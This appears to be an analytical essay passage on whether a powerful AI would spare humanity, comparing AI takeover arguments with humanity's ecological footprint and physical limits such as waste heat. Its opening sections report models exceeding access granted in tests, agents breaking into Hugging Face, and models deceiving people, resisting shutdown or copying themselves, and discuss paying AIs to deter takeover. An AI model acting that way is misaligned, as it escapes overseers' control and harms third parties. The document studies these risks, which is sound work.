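Current AI models are quite persistent. Yudkowsky cites a test in which o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to break into another computer and read a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test kept the target computer from starting, so the model searched the network, found that the testers had left the host machine's controls exposed, and used them to start a new copy of the target that printed the text. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewards a model for solving hard problems, because solving them involves noticing errors, backtracking and trying again.

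In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. This is evidence of persistence on a narrow task, not of unlimited wants.

Persistence is easy to mistake for unlimited wants. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn, but it has nothing left to pursue when the game ends. The o1 model gained more access than its testers had intended and used it to finish the task, which supports the claim that capable systems will seek *some* resources when they need them. To learn whether a system would stop once it had enough for its task, researchers would have to offer it more resources than that, with no penalty for taking them.

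Soon after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Carlsmith surveyed cases in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. He judged that the models mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as completing the task or following a goal in their instructions, though a few cases might reflect a drive for power or survival for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model rebelling to pursue some strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

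Models' statements about their own goals are weaker evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that its aim was to save lives. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to follow them in such a destructive way. The answer does suggest that the model understood what people would want. But the model had nothing to gain by answering differently, so the answer is little evidence of how much it would give up for people's sake.

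### Paying an AI to be content

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended wants when they can easily do so. An AI might, for example, want a high score for its work. If developers refuse, the AI has a reason to cheat or rebel. The author compares this to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, and most societies avoid this problem by making sure that people can get food honestly.

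To find out how much an AI wants, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no preference between the two. Then, during normal use, they would give it that payment as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

This procedure in effect tests how quickly an agent's wants level off. For an agent whose score from resources R is 1 − exp(−R/R₀), a guaranteed 4.6 R₀ is worth as much as a 99 percent chance of unlimited resources. An agent whose score rises linearly with resources would refuse any guaranteed amount less than 99 percent of the prize.

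If developers could meet all of an AI's unintended wants this way, it would have reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep doing so. An AI that was 90 percent confident would need about an 89 percent chance of success, while one that was 50 percent confident would need only about a 50 percent chance. The proposal therefore depends on developers keeping their promises and on the AI being able to tell that they do.

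The author tried a rough version on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026. In two conversations, he gave it a draft of the proposal, a history question and a choice of rewards. It could choose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation in one conversation and declined both options in the other. It generally denied having wants of the kind he described.

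This is weak evidence. In the conversation where the model chose the donation, the author had mistakenly made the guaranteed option at least as good as the gamble, so the choice doesn't show the model's attitude to risk. He also suspects the model may have thought such wants would be unwelcome. In the other conversation, a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it secretly wanted a higher number. In any case, two conversations could not show whether the model's wants have a limit, especially with about $50 at stake.

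Redwood's proposal has the same weakness as the broader argument from satiation, because one unlimited want could remain after developers had met all the others. The author says that if an AI was motivated 90 percent by easily satisfied wants and 10 percent by a wish for power, satisfying the easy wants would leave the wish for power as almost the only misaligned motive. The AI would still fear losing what developers gave it, so it would be more careful than a system that wanted only power. But the author does not expect this fear to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people.

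Developers may also undo the effect. A contented AI might stop trying when a task became difficult, which would tempt developers to train it to work harder. The author worries that this training could make the AI care less about its payments, or leave it with wants that no cheap payment could satisfy.

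## What humans did to ecosystems and how far the comparison holds

Both sides of the dispute appeal to humanity's effect on Earth, the only known case of an intelligent species reshaping a planet. Ecologists have measured that effect in several ways and found that people converted a great deal of the living world, though far less than the total conversion that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from powerful AI.

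### How much plant growth people take

The broadest measure is the *human appropriation of net primary production*, or HANPP. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows in a year, not counting what the plants burn to keep themselves alive. HANPP is the share of this growth that people harvest or prevent. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, followed it from 1910 to 2005 by adding two amounts:

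HANPP = plant matter harvested + plant growth prevented

The harvest includes crops, timber, the grass that livestock eat and the vegetation that burns in fires people start. Krausmann and colleagues calculated the growth prevented by comparing what grows on the land now with what would grow there if people had left it alone. They used a computer model to estimate the latter. Paving a meadow prevents nearly all its growth. Turning a forest into a wheat field usually prevents some, because wheat grows for only part of the year.

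By this measure, people took 13 percent of the land's potential growth in 1910 and 25 percent in 2005, when the amount taken was 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. At 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is about 18 terawatts, close to what people now get from commercial fuels and modern renewables. Farming accounts for about 85 percent of that total. Cropland grew from 7 million to 13 million square kilometres over the period. Cropland and pasture together cover around two fifths of all land without permanent ice, or 50 to 60 million square kilometres, depending on what one counts as pasture.

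Farmers also got much better at growing crops. The table shows what happened to the growth that natural vegetation would have produced on cropland. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Share of potential growth on cropland | 1910 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 49% | 21% |
| Harvested | 41% | 69% |
| Left for everything else | 10% | 10% |

Higher yields brought the average field closer to the productivity of the vegetation it had replaced, but people harvested the whole gain. Wild plants and animals on that field still had a tenth of what the original vegetation had produced, while the area of cropland nearly doubled.

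### Efficiency and rebound

Between 1910 and 2005, the world's population grew 3.7-fold and its economy 17.6-fold, while human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) only slightly more than doubled. If HANPP per person had stayed at its 1910 level, the total would have reached about 44 percent of the land's potential plant growth instead of 25 percent.

Fossil fuels explain part of the difference. People burned coal, oil and gas instead of firewood, and tractors replaced animals that needed feeding. Krausmann and colleagues report that draft animals in Austria took 15 to 20 percent of all farmland and plant harvest before 1950. Some of the land the animals no longer needed went back to forest, and farmers used the rest for other crops.

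Economists call it *rebound* when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. In the extreme case, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865, people use more than they would have if efficiency had never improved. Krausmann and colleagues think higher yields had the opposite effect, and that HANPP would have risen much further without them. That comparison assumes that just as many people would have been alive, and would have eaten as well, with the yields of 1910, which seems doubtful because cheap food helped the population grow. The figures show that a century of rising efficiency never made the world total fall, but they don't show how large the rebound was.

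HANPP stopped rising in some places. In the rich Western countries, it rose from 18 percent of potential plant growth to 23 percent in the 1980s and then levelled off. These countries export a lot of food, so they don't seem to have managed this simply by moving their farming abroad. In the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, HANPP fell from 22 to 16 percent after 1990 because the farming system collapsed and people stopped using land, not because they had become kinder to nature.

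Krausmann and colleagues project that HANPP will reach only 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past trends continue, but 44 percent if people also grow enough plants for fuel to supply another 250 exajoules a year. This suggests that HANPP grew slowly over the last century largely because people got most of their energy from sources other than living things.

### Animals by weight

Living mammals weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes in total, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which uses estimates that Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published in 2023. People make up 36 percent of that weight, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. More than half of the wild mammals, by weight, live in the sea. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

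The total weight of humans is the number of people multiplied by an average of 50 kilograms. The weight of wild mammals is harder to estimate. Greenspoon and colleagues had whole-population counts for only about 6 percent of land species, including most of the heavy ones, and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Critics led by Santini proposed working from local population densities instead, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, against Greenspoon's 20 million or so for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species made up about 85 percent of the 55 million tonnes and that the method gave unreasonably large populations. The dispute makes little difference here, because even with the critics' figure, wild mammals would be only about 8 percent of the total for all mammals.

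A newer study by Greenspoon's group goes back to 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes then and weigh 60 million now, a fall of 70 percent. The publisher's summary at Nature Asia gives a more cautious figure, a fall of more than half. People and domestic animals together weighed about as much as wild mammals in 1850, and now weigh about 18 times as much as wild mammals do.

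Much of the decline since 1850 was in the sea, where marine mammals fell from 130 million tonnes to about 40 million. On land, most of the decline happened before 1850. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* that wild mammals weighed roughly ten times as much before the extinctions that began about 50,000 years ago as they do today. Those early losses came long before farming or industry, and people with spears and fire seem to have caused many of them.

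The total weight of land mammals has grown several times over since prehistoric times. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the usual estimate for prehistoric mammals is very uncertain and may be too low. If it is, the total has risen less than usually thought, and wild mammals have declined more. Either way, people took food that wild animals had been eating and produced more by adding fertiliser, better crops and fossil energy. They gave nearly all the resulting food to themselves and to animals they found useful.

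### Things people made

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the mass of everything alive with the mass of everything people have built. They estimated the dry mass of living things at 1.1 trillion tonnes and found that human-made objects would outweigh them in 2020, give or take six years. They counted only solid objects still in use, and including landfills and demolished buildings would make the date earlier. Around 1900, human-made objects weighed about 3 percent as much as living things, according to the Weizmann Institute's *The anthropocene is upon us*, and their mass has since doubled roughly every 20 years.

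The weight of human-made material is a weak measure of harm to nature, because most of it is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, which came from quarries and not from forests. It is a better measure of human wants. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, and people in rich countries don't eat much more than their grandparents did, but demand for materials has kept growing. The figures for plant growth provide some evidence that intelligent agents stop when they have enough, but the figures for materials provide very little.

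### Recorded extinctions

People have driven fewer species extinct than one might expect from the loss of animal mass. Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that disappeared over the past 500 years. They found that extinctions among plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects) peaked about a century ago and have since declined, according to their university's article *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025).

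An earlier paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025), examined genera, which are groups of closely related species. It found that 102 genera had gone extinct since 1500, or 0.45 percent of those that conservation scientists have assessed. Three quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands. Losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

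The slowdown may partly reflect which species people have studied. Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) notes that scientists have formally assessed only about 7.5 percent of known plants and animals, and that Wiens and Saban had data on only 3 percent of arthropod genera. Extinctions of undescribed species go unrecorded, and it can take decades to establish that a species is gone. Another 37 genera are "possibly extinct", and those disappeared fastest in the 1960s.

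Even the recorded losses are fast by natural standards. Scientists have assessed about 163,000 species, so 912 extinctions in 500 years works out at

912 / (163,000 × 500) ≈ 11 per million species per year.

*Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* gives the natural rate as between 0.1 and 1 per million, so this is roughly 10 to 100 times as fast. Allowing for unrecorded extinctions, the same paper estimates that the current rate is 100 to 1,000 times the natural one. Wiens still told Science News that he doubts this amounts to a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs, since at least 75 percent of species vanished in each past mass extinction. Saban doesn't want anyone to take the study as a reason to relax.

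The past extinction rate is a poor guide to what comes next, because the causes have changed. Most extinct species lived on islands, where animals that people had brought, such as rats, pigs and goats, ate them or their food. Most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat. Farmland can expand for a long time before it covers the last place a widespread animal lives, so these extinctions may take longer to appear in the record.

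### Mostly side effects

People did most of this damage while trying to get food, fuel and somewhere to live. Cattle and other grazing animals occupy 70 percent of the land that people have cleared in the Amazon, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. The ranchers wanted pasture, and the harm to the forest's inhabitants was a side effect, as it was for the toads at Kihansi. Some harm was even less deliberate. People accidentally brought black rats to Christmas Island, and the shrew that lived only there declined sharply after the rats arrived with new diseases, according to the editorial *Islands*. Conservationists have recently declared the shrew extinct.

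Whales are different, because whalers wanted the animals themselves for their oil and meat, and hunters in Central Africa also want the animals themselves. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals alive in the region's forests at any one time in 2000.

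People have also killed animals they saw as a threat. From 1888 to 1909, the government of Tasmania paid more than 2,000 bounties on the thylacine, a marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Such killing is closer to Soares's argument that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival than to his argument about resources.

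All three motives appear in the arguments about AI, but in human history some have mattered much more than others. Hunting probably did the most damage to the largest animals, and farming has done the most to the land. Killing off animals seen as a threat has been rarer, perhaps because few are dangerous enough to be worth the effort.

### What people left, and why

The simplest reason so much nature survives is that people had no good use for the land it occupies. About a quarter of the world's vegetated land shows little human influence, and most of that is too cold, dry, steep or remote to farm. This protection lasts only until somebody finds a use for the land. The Kihansi Gorge, which was useless for farming, was very valuable to an electricity company.

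People also keep what they depend on. They look after crops, cattle and some of the forests that protect their water supply, and they have begun to worry about bees. Other species, such as dogs and mountain gorillas, do well because people enjoy them. In the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016. Guards protect the gorillas, vets treat the sick ones, and Rwanda has charged foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with them.

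Laws can also protect wildlife. A ban on commercial hunting of the great whales took effect about 40 years ago, and some species have recovered, though the Weizmann Institute says overall recovery has been achieved "only very partially". In the Caatinga, a dry forest in Brazil, the typical site has lost 77 percent of its larger mammals by weight, according to *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga*, and the sites with the most remaining are in protected areas. But governments often put parks on land nobody wanted anyway, which makes the parks look more effective than they are.

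A law also needs somebody to enforce it. Comoé in Ivory Coast has been a national park since 1968, but *Large mammal population trends in Comoé National Park (1958–2022)* found that the total weight of its large wild herbivores fell from the early 1980s until 2010. It then recovered strongly, though by 2022 livestock made up a fifth of the park's herbivores by weight.

Protected areas covered 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland water and 8.4 percent of its sea, according to a 2024 United Nations count. The Paulson Institute, a research organisation in Chicago, and its partners estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019. World output that year was about $87 trillion, so conservation received around 0.15 percent of it. They also estimated that reversing the decline of nature would cost $722 billion to $967 billion a year, or about 1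 percent of output.

### Chimpanzees, cows and a millionth

Yudkowsky and Soares use this record to show the effects of indifference. Their book gives the example of orangutans, and a page on the If Anyone Builds It website adds the two species of chimpanzee, the common chimpanzee and the bonobo. Both are endangered, even though many people try to protect them, because others want the land and wood. People who already have plenty of land still take the chimpanzees' forest, because they can keep both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas, which share ancestors with humans and whose future now depends on what people decide to do.

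The chimpanzee example is a good one, but it has complications. Hunters also shoot chimpanzees for meat, and according to the wild meat study, the spread of guns threatens primates across Central Africa. Many of these hunters are poor and have few other sources of meat or income, so they may care about chimpanzees but need the money more. Humanity has plenty of land, but a family at the edge of a forest doesn't, because it can't farm a field in Canada. A powerful AI system with industry across the Solar System would be less like that family than like humanity as a whole, if humanity could act as one.

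Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the same record, claiming that humanity would give weaker creatures well over a millionth of its resources. He says people care a little about what cows want, for example, and kill them only when doing so meaningfully helps with some other goal.

The spending figures support his claim about the millionth. Conservation spending is 0.15 percent of world output, or 1,500 millionths. Some of that money protects water supplies, fisheries and tourism, and much of the rest reflects a love of landscapes or rare species more than concern for individual animals. Even if only a thousandth of the spending came from caring about what the animals wanted, it would still be 1.5 millionths of world output.

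Cows are an awkward example, though. People kill hundreds of millions of cattle a year, and many of those who eat them could live well on something else. They gain something from eating beef instead of beans, but not a great deal. So people's concern for cows is apparently too weak to outweigh a preference for beef, although it may be strong enough to stop them from killing cows for no benefit.

The record fits an account in which people care about other species far more than Christiano's argument requires, but not enough to spare them. People spent 0.15 percent of their output on conservation when it needed about 1 percent, and leaving the land untouched would have meant giving up most of their food. An AI that controlled the Sun's output and cared about people a thousandth as much as people care about nature would still care more than enough to spare humanity, because by Christiano's guess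 that would take at most a billionth of its resources. If the same AI were confined to Earth and in a hurry, its position would be much like the ranchers', because sparing humanity would take a far larger share of what it had.

That calculation suggests that people who cite the chimpanzees as proof of indifference or conservation budgets as proof of safety are leaving out how much it would take to show restraint. It doesn't show whether an AI would care.

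### Where people and machines differ

People depend on living things, and a machine might not. We need soil, pollinators and breathable air, which gives even a selfish person some reason to stop before everything is gone. An AI that ran its own mines and power stations would have no such reason, and might prefer a world without oxygen, which rusts metal. In this respect the human record is too reassuring. But dependence is also why people took so much. Farming accounts for about 85 percent of human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), and a machine doesn't eat. Since a solar panel collects about 33 times as much energy as plants on the same ground, a machine economy the size of ours could leave most of the world's farmland alone. Independence from nature would therefore help ecosystems if the machines used few resources, and harm them if they used a great deal.

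A superintelligence should have much better foresight than humans have had. The first hunters to reach Australia and the Americas didn't know how many giant animals there were or how slowly they bred, and ships carried rats to islands by accident. Since introduced species were the main cause of island extinctions, people with perfect foresight and their usual mild concern might have prevented a large share of all recorded losses. Better foresight would therefore help us if AI systems care somewhat, but not if they are indifferent, because an indifferent agent that foresees the damage has no reason to avoid it. Many twentieth-century whalers went on hunting even though they knew that whales were becoming scarce.

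Humanity is also made up of many actors. Most people would probably prefer that chimpanzees survived, but a few thousand hunters and loggers can thwart them. A single AI system with a mild preference for sparing Earth could act on it everywhere, with nobody to undercut it. But when people have saved part of nature, it was almost always because somebody objected to its destruction. Herpetologists defended the toads and protesters defended the whales, and neither group had to persuade everyone before it could start. A single system that didn't care would have no minority inside it to object. One dominant system would therefore make the result more extreme in either direction, and a mixed outcome like the one humans have produced, with parks surrounded by farmland, would be less likely.

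*Population growth* is less reassuring, because the human record is probably too optimistic a guide to AI on this point. HANPP is rising slowly in part because people are having fewer children, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak this century. People had fewer children because they became richer, better educated and able to choose, and because raising a child takes about twenty years of work, not because they wanted to protect wildlife. Copying a program takes minutes once there is a computer to run it on. The number of AI systems would depend on how fast their owners, or the systems themselves, could build computers and power stations, and there is no obvious reason that wealth would slow this down.

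Humans and powerful AI systems may also differ in their *ability to replace what is gone*. People often protect species because extinction is permanent, and their attempts at repair are often poor, as with the spray toads. A much more capable system might be able to rebuild a forest or a species from stored records. It could then convert first and restore later, and an AI that cared slightly about nature might decide that the records were enough. The ability to restore would help species in the long run, but converting first would be very bad for anything alive at the time.

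The last difference, and the one Christiano relies on most, is that developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Chimpanzees and other wild animals had no comparable influence on human values. If an AI learned human attitudes faithfully, it would have better reasons to care about us than we had to care about toads, because nearly all the writers it learned from considered people the most important things in the world.

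The same training could also turn out worse. Human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and the people who wrote it were often kind only to those they counted as their own. The same person may spend thousands on a sick dog and never think about pigs. An AI could learn to care only about its own group and exclude humans from it. Training on human data makes total indifference less likely, in my reading of the evidence, but it does not ensure that an AI would care about us as that person cares about the dog.

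Another difference is that people sometimes leave. Wildlife returned to farms in Eastern Europe because the farmers had gone, and people often imagine forests growing back over empty cities after a human catastrophe. If machines displaced people to use the planet's resources, they would still be using them afterwards. Ecosystems could recover only if the machines moved elsewhere or chose to allow it.

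### Survival of a species, its members and its way of life

Nearly all mammal species have survived the past five centuries, but wild mammals have become much scarcer. By the counts Wiens and Saban used, about 90 of some 6,200 mammal species, or 1.4 percent, have gone extinct since 1500. Over a much shorter period, wild mammals lost around 70 percent of their total weight. Some animals, meanwhile, have become enormously numerous but have lost almost all control over their lives.

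| | The species | Its numbers | Its way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals in general | 1.4% of species extinct since 1500 | Total weight down about 70% since 1850 | Still their own, on less land |
| Cattle | The wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct | 38% of the weight of all mammals | People decide what they eat, when they breed and when they die |
| Mountain gorillas | Surviving | A little over 1,000, and rising | Mostly their own, under guard |
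| Kihansi spray toad | Surviving, mainly in captivity | About 20,000 in the wild before the dam, few or none now | Glass tanks with artificial mist |

If an AI treated humans as humans have treated wild mammals, humanity would survive but billions of people would die. Greenblatt expects something close to this after an AI takeover. If it treated us like cattle, there might be more people than ever, but few of us would consider that a good outcome.

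The gorillas have the best outcome in the table, and many people would accept something like it if the alternative were extinction. But a gorilla with enough forest, food and other gorillas has most of what a gorilla's life ever contained, while people also make laws, start companies, argue about the future and expect the result to depend on them. A well-run reserve could give people food, safety and each other, but whoever ran it would decide their future for them.

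## How physical limits cap growth, and whether the caps protect life on Earth

Without falling birth rates to slow it, a machine economy might keep growing until physical limits stopped it. If those limits took effect before conditions became unbearable for living things, much of life on Earth would survive regardless of the machines' goals.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Motors, lamps and computers warm their surroundings, and Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it to space. A warmer planet radiates more, so a steady new source of heat warms the surface until the extra radiation equals the added heat.

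At present the effect is tiny. Spread over the whole surface of the Earth, humanity's 20 terawatts come to

2.0 × 10¹³ W / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m².

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air contribute about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

Heat from human energy use equal to 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts would add about 3.3 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Producing that much heat would take 85 times as much energy as people use now. At 2.3 percent growth a year, slightly above the average for the industrial era, energy use would reach that level in about 195 years. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned of this in 1969, calculating that human heat could rival the Sun's within two centuries.

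Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple formula:

ΔT / T₀ = [1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A))]^(1/4) − 1.

Here T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the intensity of sunlight, and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The formula gives 1 degree of warming for 3.3 watts per square metre. That is probably too low, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect about 3 degrees of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and waste heat adding the same amount of energy should have a broadly similar effect. Balbi and Lingam say their figures are best read as underestimates.

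Their first threshold for habitability is rapid warming of about 6 degrees, which one modelling study found might collapse biodiversity worldwide. The second is about 42 degrees, at which the planet could lose much of its liquid water. They also mention an earlier estimate that heat stress at about 12 degrees could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, but they think ecosystems might collapse before that. By the formula, warming would reach 6 degrees at around 520 times present energy use and 12 degrees at around 1,100 times. If waste heat warms the planet as strongly as carbon dioxide does, warming would reach 6 degrees at about 200 times present energy use.

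More efficient machines would not postpone this for long. Even if engineers cut waste heat to a tenth, growth of 2.3 percent a year would bring it back to its original level in a century.

### The ground that solar farms would cover

These figures apply to energy from fuel, whether coal, uranium or the hydrogen in a fusion reactor. Solar panels on the ground add heat only if they are darker than whatever they cover, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

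Suppose a black solar panel with 20 percent efficiency covers pale desert that used to reflect 30 percent of the light. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the panel delivers 20 watts of electricity, and Earth absorbs 30 watts more. Over a dark forest, a panel might add almost no heat. Deserts are the best place for panels if the aim is to save wildlife, but panels there add more heat than they would over darker land.

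Land limits how far solar power can grow. At 33 watts per square metre, solar panels covering an area the size of the Sahara would supply about 15 times present energy use. Supplying 85 times present use would take 52 million square kilometres, about as much land as all the world's crops and pasture occupy.

| Threshold | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from now | Years at 2.3% growth |
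|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms cover an area the size of the Sahara | 15 | 3.9 | 120 |
| Waste heat equals 1% of intercepted sunlight | 85 | 6.4 | 195 |
| Solar farms cover all land | 250 | 8 | 240 |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 6 degrees (simple formula) | 520 | 9 | 275 |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 12 degrees (simple formula) | 1,100 | 10 | 310 |

An industry that ran on sunlight alone would therefore cover the land that most terrestrial life lives on before its heat became lethal. It could then spread onto the sea. Panels over the entire planet would supply about 840 times present energy use, which allows fewer than ten doublings.

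### Boiling the oceans

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention "boiling the oceans" as one way industrial expansion might kill people. The phrase can mean that industry supplies the heat to boil the sea directly, or that it uses far less power but still gives off enough heat to start a process that eventually evaporates the sea.

This process is called a *runaway greenhouse*. Today some of the heat from the ground escapes straight to space, at wavelengths that water vapour mostly lets through. As the planet warms, more water evaporates and the air becomes opaque at those wavelengths too. Only the upper air can then radiate to space, and it stays at roughly the same temperature however hot the ground becomes, so the planet's heat loss stops rising. If the planet absorbs more energy than this maximum, it keeps getting hotter. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) notes that Venus probably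 went through something like this.

Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, put the maximum at 282 watts per square metre. Earth now absorbs 239.4, so the simplest estimate of the extra heat needed is

282 − 239.4 ≈ 43 W/m²,

or about 1,100 times what people produce now. The real margin may be smaller because moister air also absorbs more sunlight. In one version of the model, which allows for dry air and some cloud, 24 watts per square metre of extra heating would be enough if greenhouse gases were at their preindustrial level. With an extreme amount of greenhouse gas from human activity, 8 watts would do. These correspond to about 610 and 200 times present energy use.

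Models differ on the maximum heat loss, with published values ranging from 280 to 310 watts per square metre, according to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026). The paper also considers planets that exceed the limit only because tides heat them from inside, in addition to the heat they get from sunlight. Waste heat would add to the heat from sunlight in the same way.

Some studies instead calculate how much brighter the Sun would have to be. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) used a three-dimensional climate model and found a threshold of 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, against 340 today. Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu (2026), in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model*, place the limit at 0.966 of Earth's present distance from the Sun, where sunlight is about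 7 percent stronger. If Earth absorbed 70 percent of the extra light, these results would correspond to 24 and 17 watts per square metre of waste heat. Without an extreme rise in greenhouse gases, the estimates therefore range from about 400 to 1,800 times present energy use, or roughly nine to eleven doublings.

Passing the limit would not make the sea boil at once. *Swansong Biospheres* (2012) gives the number of water molecules in the ocean as 4.4 × 10⁴⁶, which weigh about 1.3 × 10²¹ kilograms. Heating that much water from 4°C to 100°C takes around 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3 × 10²⁷ joules, though the rising pressure of the steam would change these figures somewhat. At today's rate of energy use, people would need more than five million years to supply that much energy in total.

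The table shows how long various stages would take for a given *net heating*, meaning the heat the planet gains minus what it loses to space. The third column assumes that the heat at first stays in the top 100 metres of the sea.

| Net heating | Compared with sunlight Earth intercepts | Top 100 m of sea warms by 12 degrees | Whole ocean reaches 100°C | Whole ocean turns to steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
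| 5 × 10¹⁵ W (10 W/m²) | 3% | 11 years | 3,100 years | 22,000 years |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | equal | 4 months | 94 years | 650 years |
| 1.1 × 10²⁰ W | 650 times | 5 hours | 53 days | 1 year |

In every row, the surface becomes unlivable long before the sea is gone. Goldblatt and colleagues likewise describe a runaway greenhouse as sterilising the planet "en route". *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) modelled the climate after the runaway begins, but its simulations stopped once 10 or 15 metres of water had evaporated because complete evaporation would take too long.

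An AI system could kill nearly everything on Earth's surface with far less heat than it would take to boil the oceans, so "boiling the oceans" is a misleading measure of the danger. Boiling them within a year would take over five million times humanity's present power use. Seawater contains enough fuel for this, since fusing about one part in 5,000 of its heavy hydrogen would release the necessary heat. But the system would also need an enormous number of reactors and a reason to run them on Earth.

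Machines would have their own reasons to avoid a full runaway greenhouse effect. In the cloud-free model by Goldblatt and colleagues, the surface temperature stabilizes only at about 1,600 kelvin, which would ruin almost any factory on the ground. The model also suggests that the planet could stay that hot under today's sunlight after the extra heating stopped. But machines could tolerate 12 degrees of warming far better than people can, so a system that stayed safely below the runaway limit could still make much of the planet uninhabitable for people.

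Powerful AI systems could also get around the limit on waste heat by using a sunshade. If the shade blocked all the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, industry could release the same amount of heat, about 6,000 times present energy use, without warming the planet. But plants would die from lack of light.

### How fast industry could grow

At 2.3 percent growth, people would have about two centuries to deal with waste heat. Machines that build more machines could greatly shorten that time.

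Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, described this possibility in a 2025 essay, *The industrial explosion*, which predicts three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories. Finally, tiny machines assemble products almost atom by atom.

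The essay tentatively estimates that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, robot factories could double in number about once a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The essay also predicts that growth will speed up as manufacturers learn from experience, with the growth rate doubling after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times.

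Suppose such an industry starts with 1 percent of present energy use. After 13 doublings, its waste heat would equal 1 percent of intercepted sunlight, with an effect like doubled carbon dioxide. After about 17, it would reach Goldblatt and colleagues' 43 watts per square metre, the level for a runaway greenhouse. If the industry doubled every year, it would reach these levels in 13 and 17 years. If its growth rate doubled after every three doublings, all 17 would take less than six years. Because only four doublings separate the two levels, there could be very little time to react.

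In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for industry doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. At that pace, 17 doublings would take four months. MIRI's claim that industry could make Earth uninhabitable within months therefore requires doubling times of weeks at most, or an industry that starts much larger.

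One reader of *The industrial explosion* thought growth would be faster than its estimates, because a superintelligence would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. Another thought the essay underestimated the shortest possible doubling time for solar-powered factories, because they first have to collect the energy to copy themselves.

The second objection seems strong. Suppose it takes a billion joules to make each square metre of solar panel along with its share of the factory. At 33 watts per square metre, the panel would take about a year to collect that much energy. Even if the factory used all its energy to grow, it would double only about every eight months. To double in a week, it would have to make each square metre with 29 million joules, less than the energy in a litre of petrol. Nuclear power might avoid this limit, but reactors also take energy and time to build.

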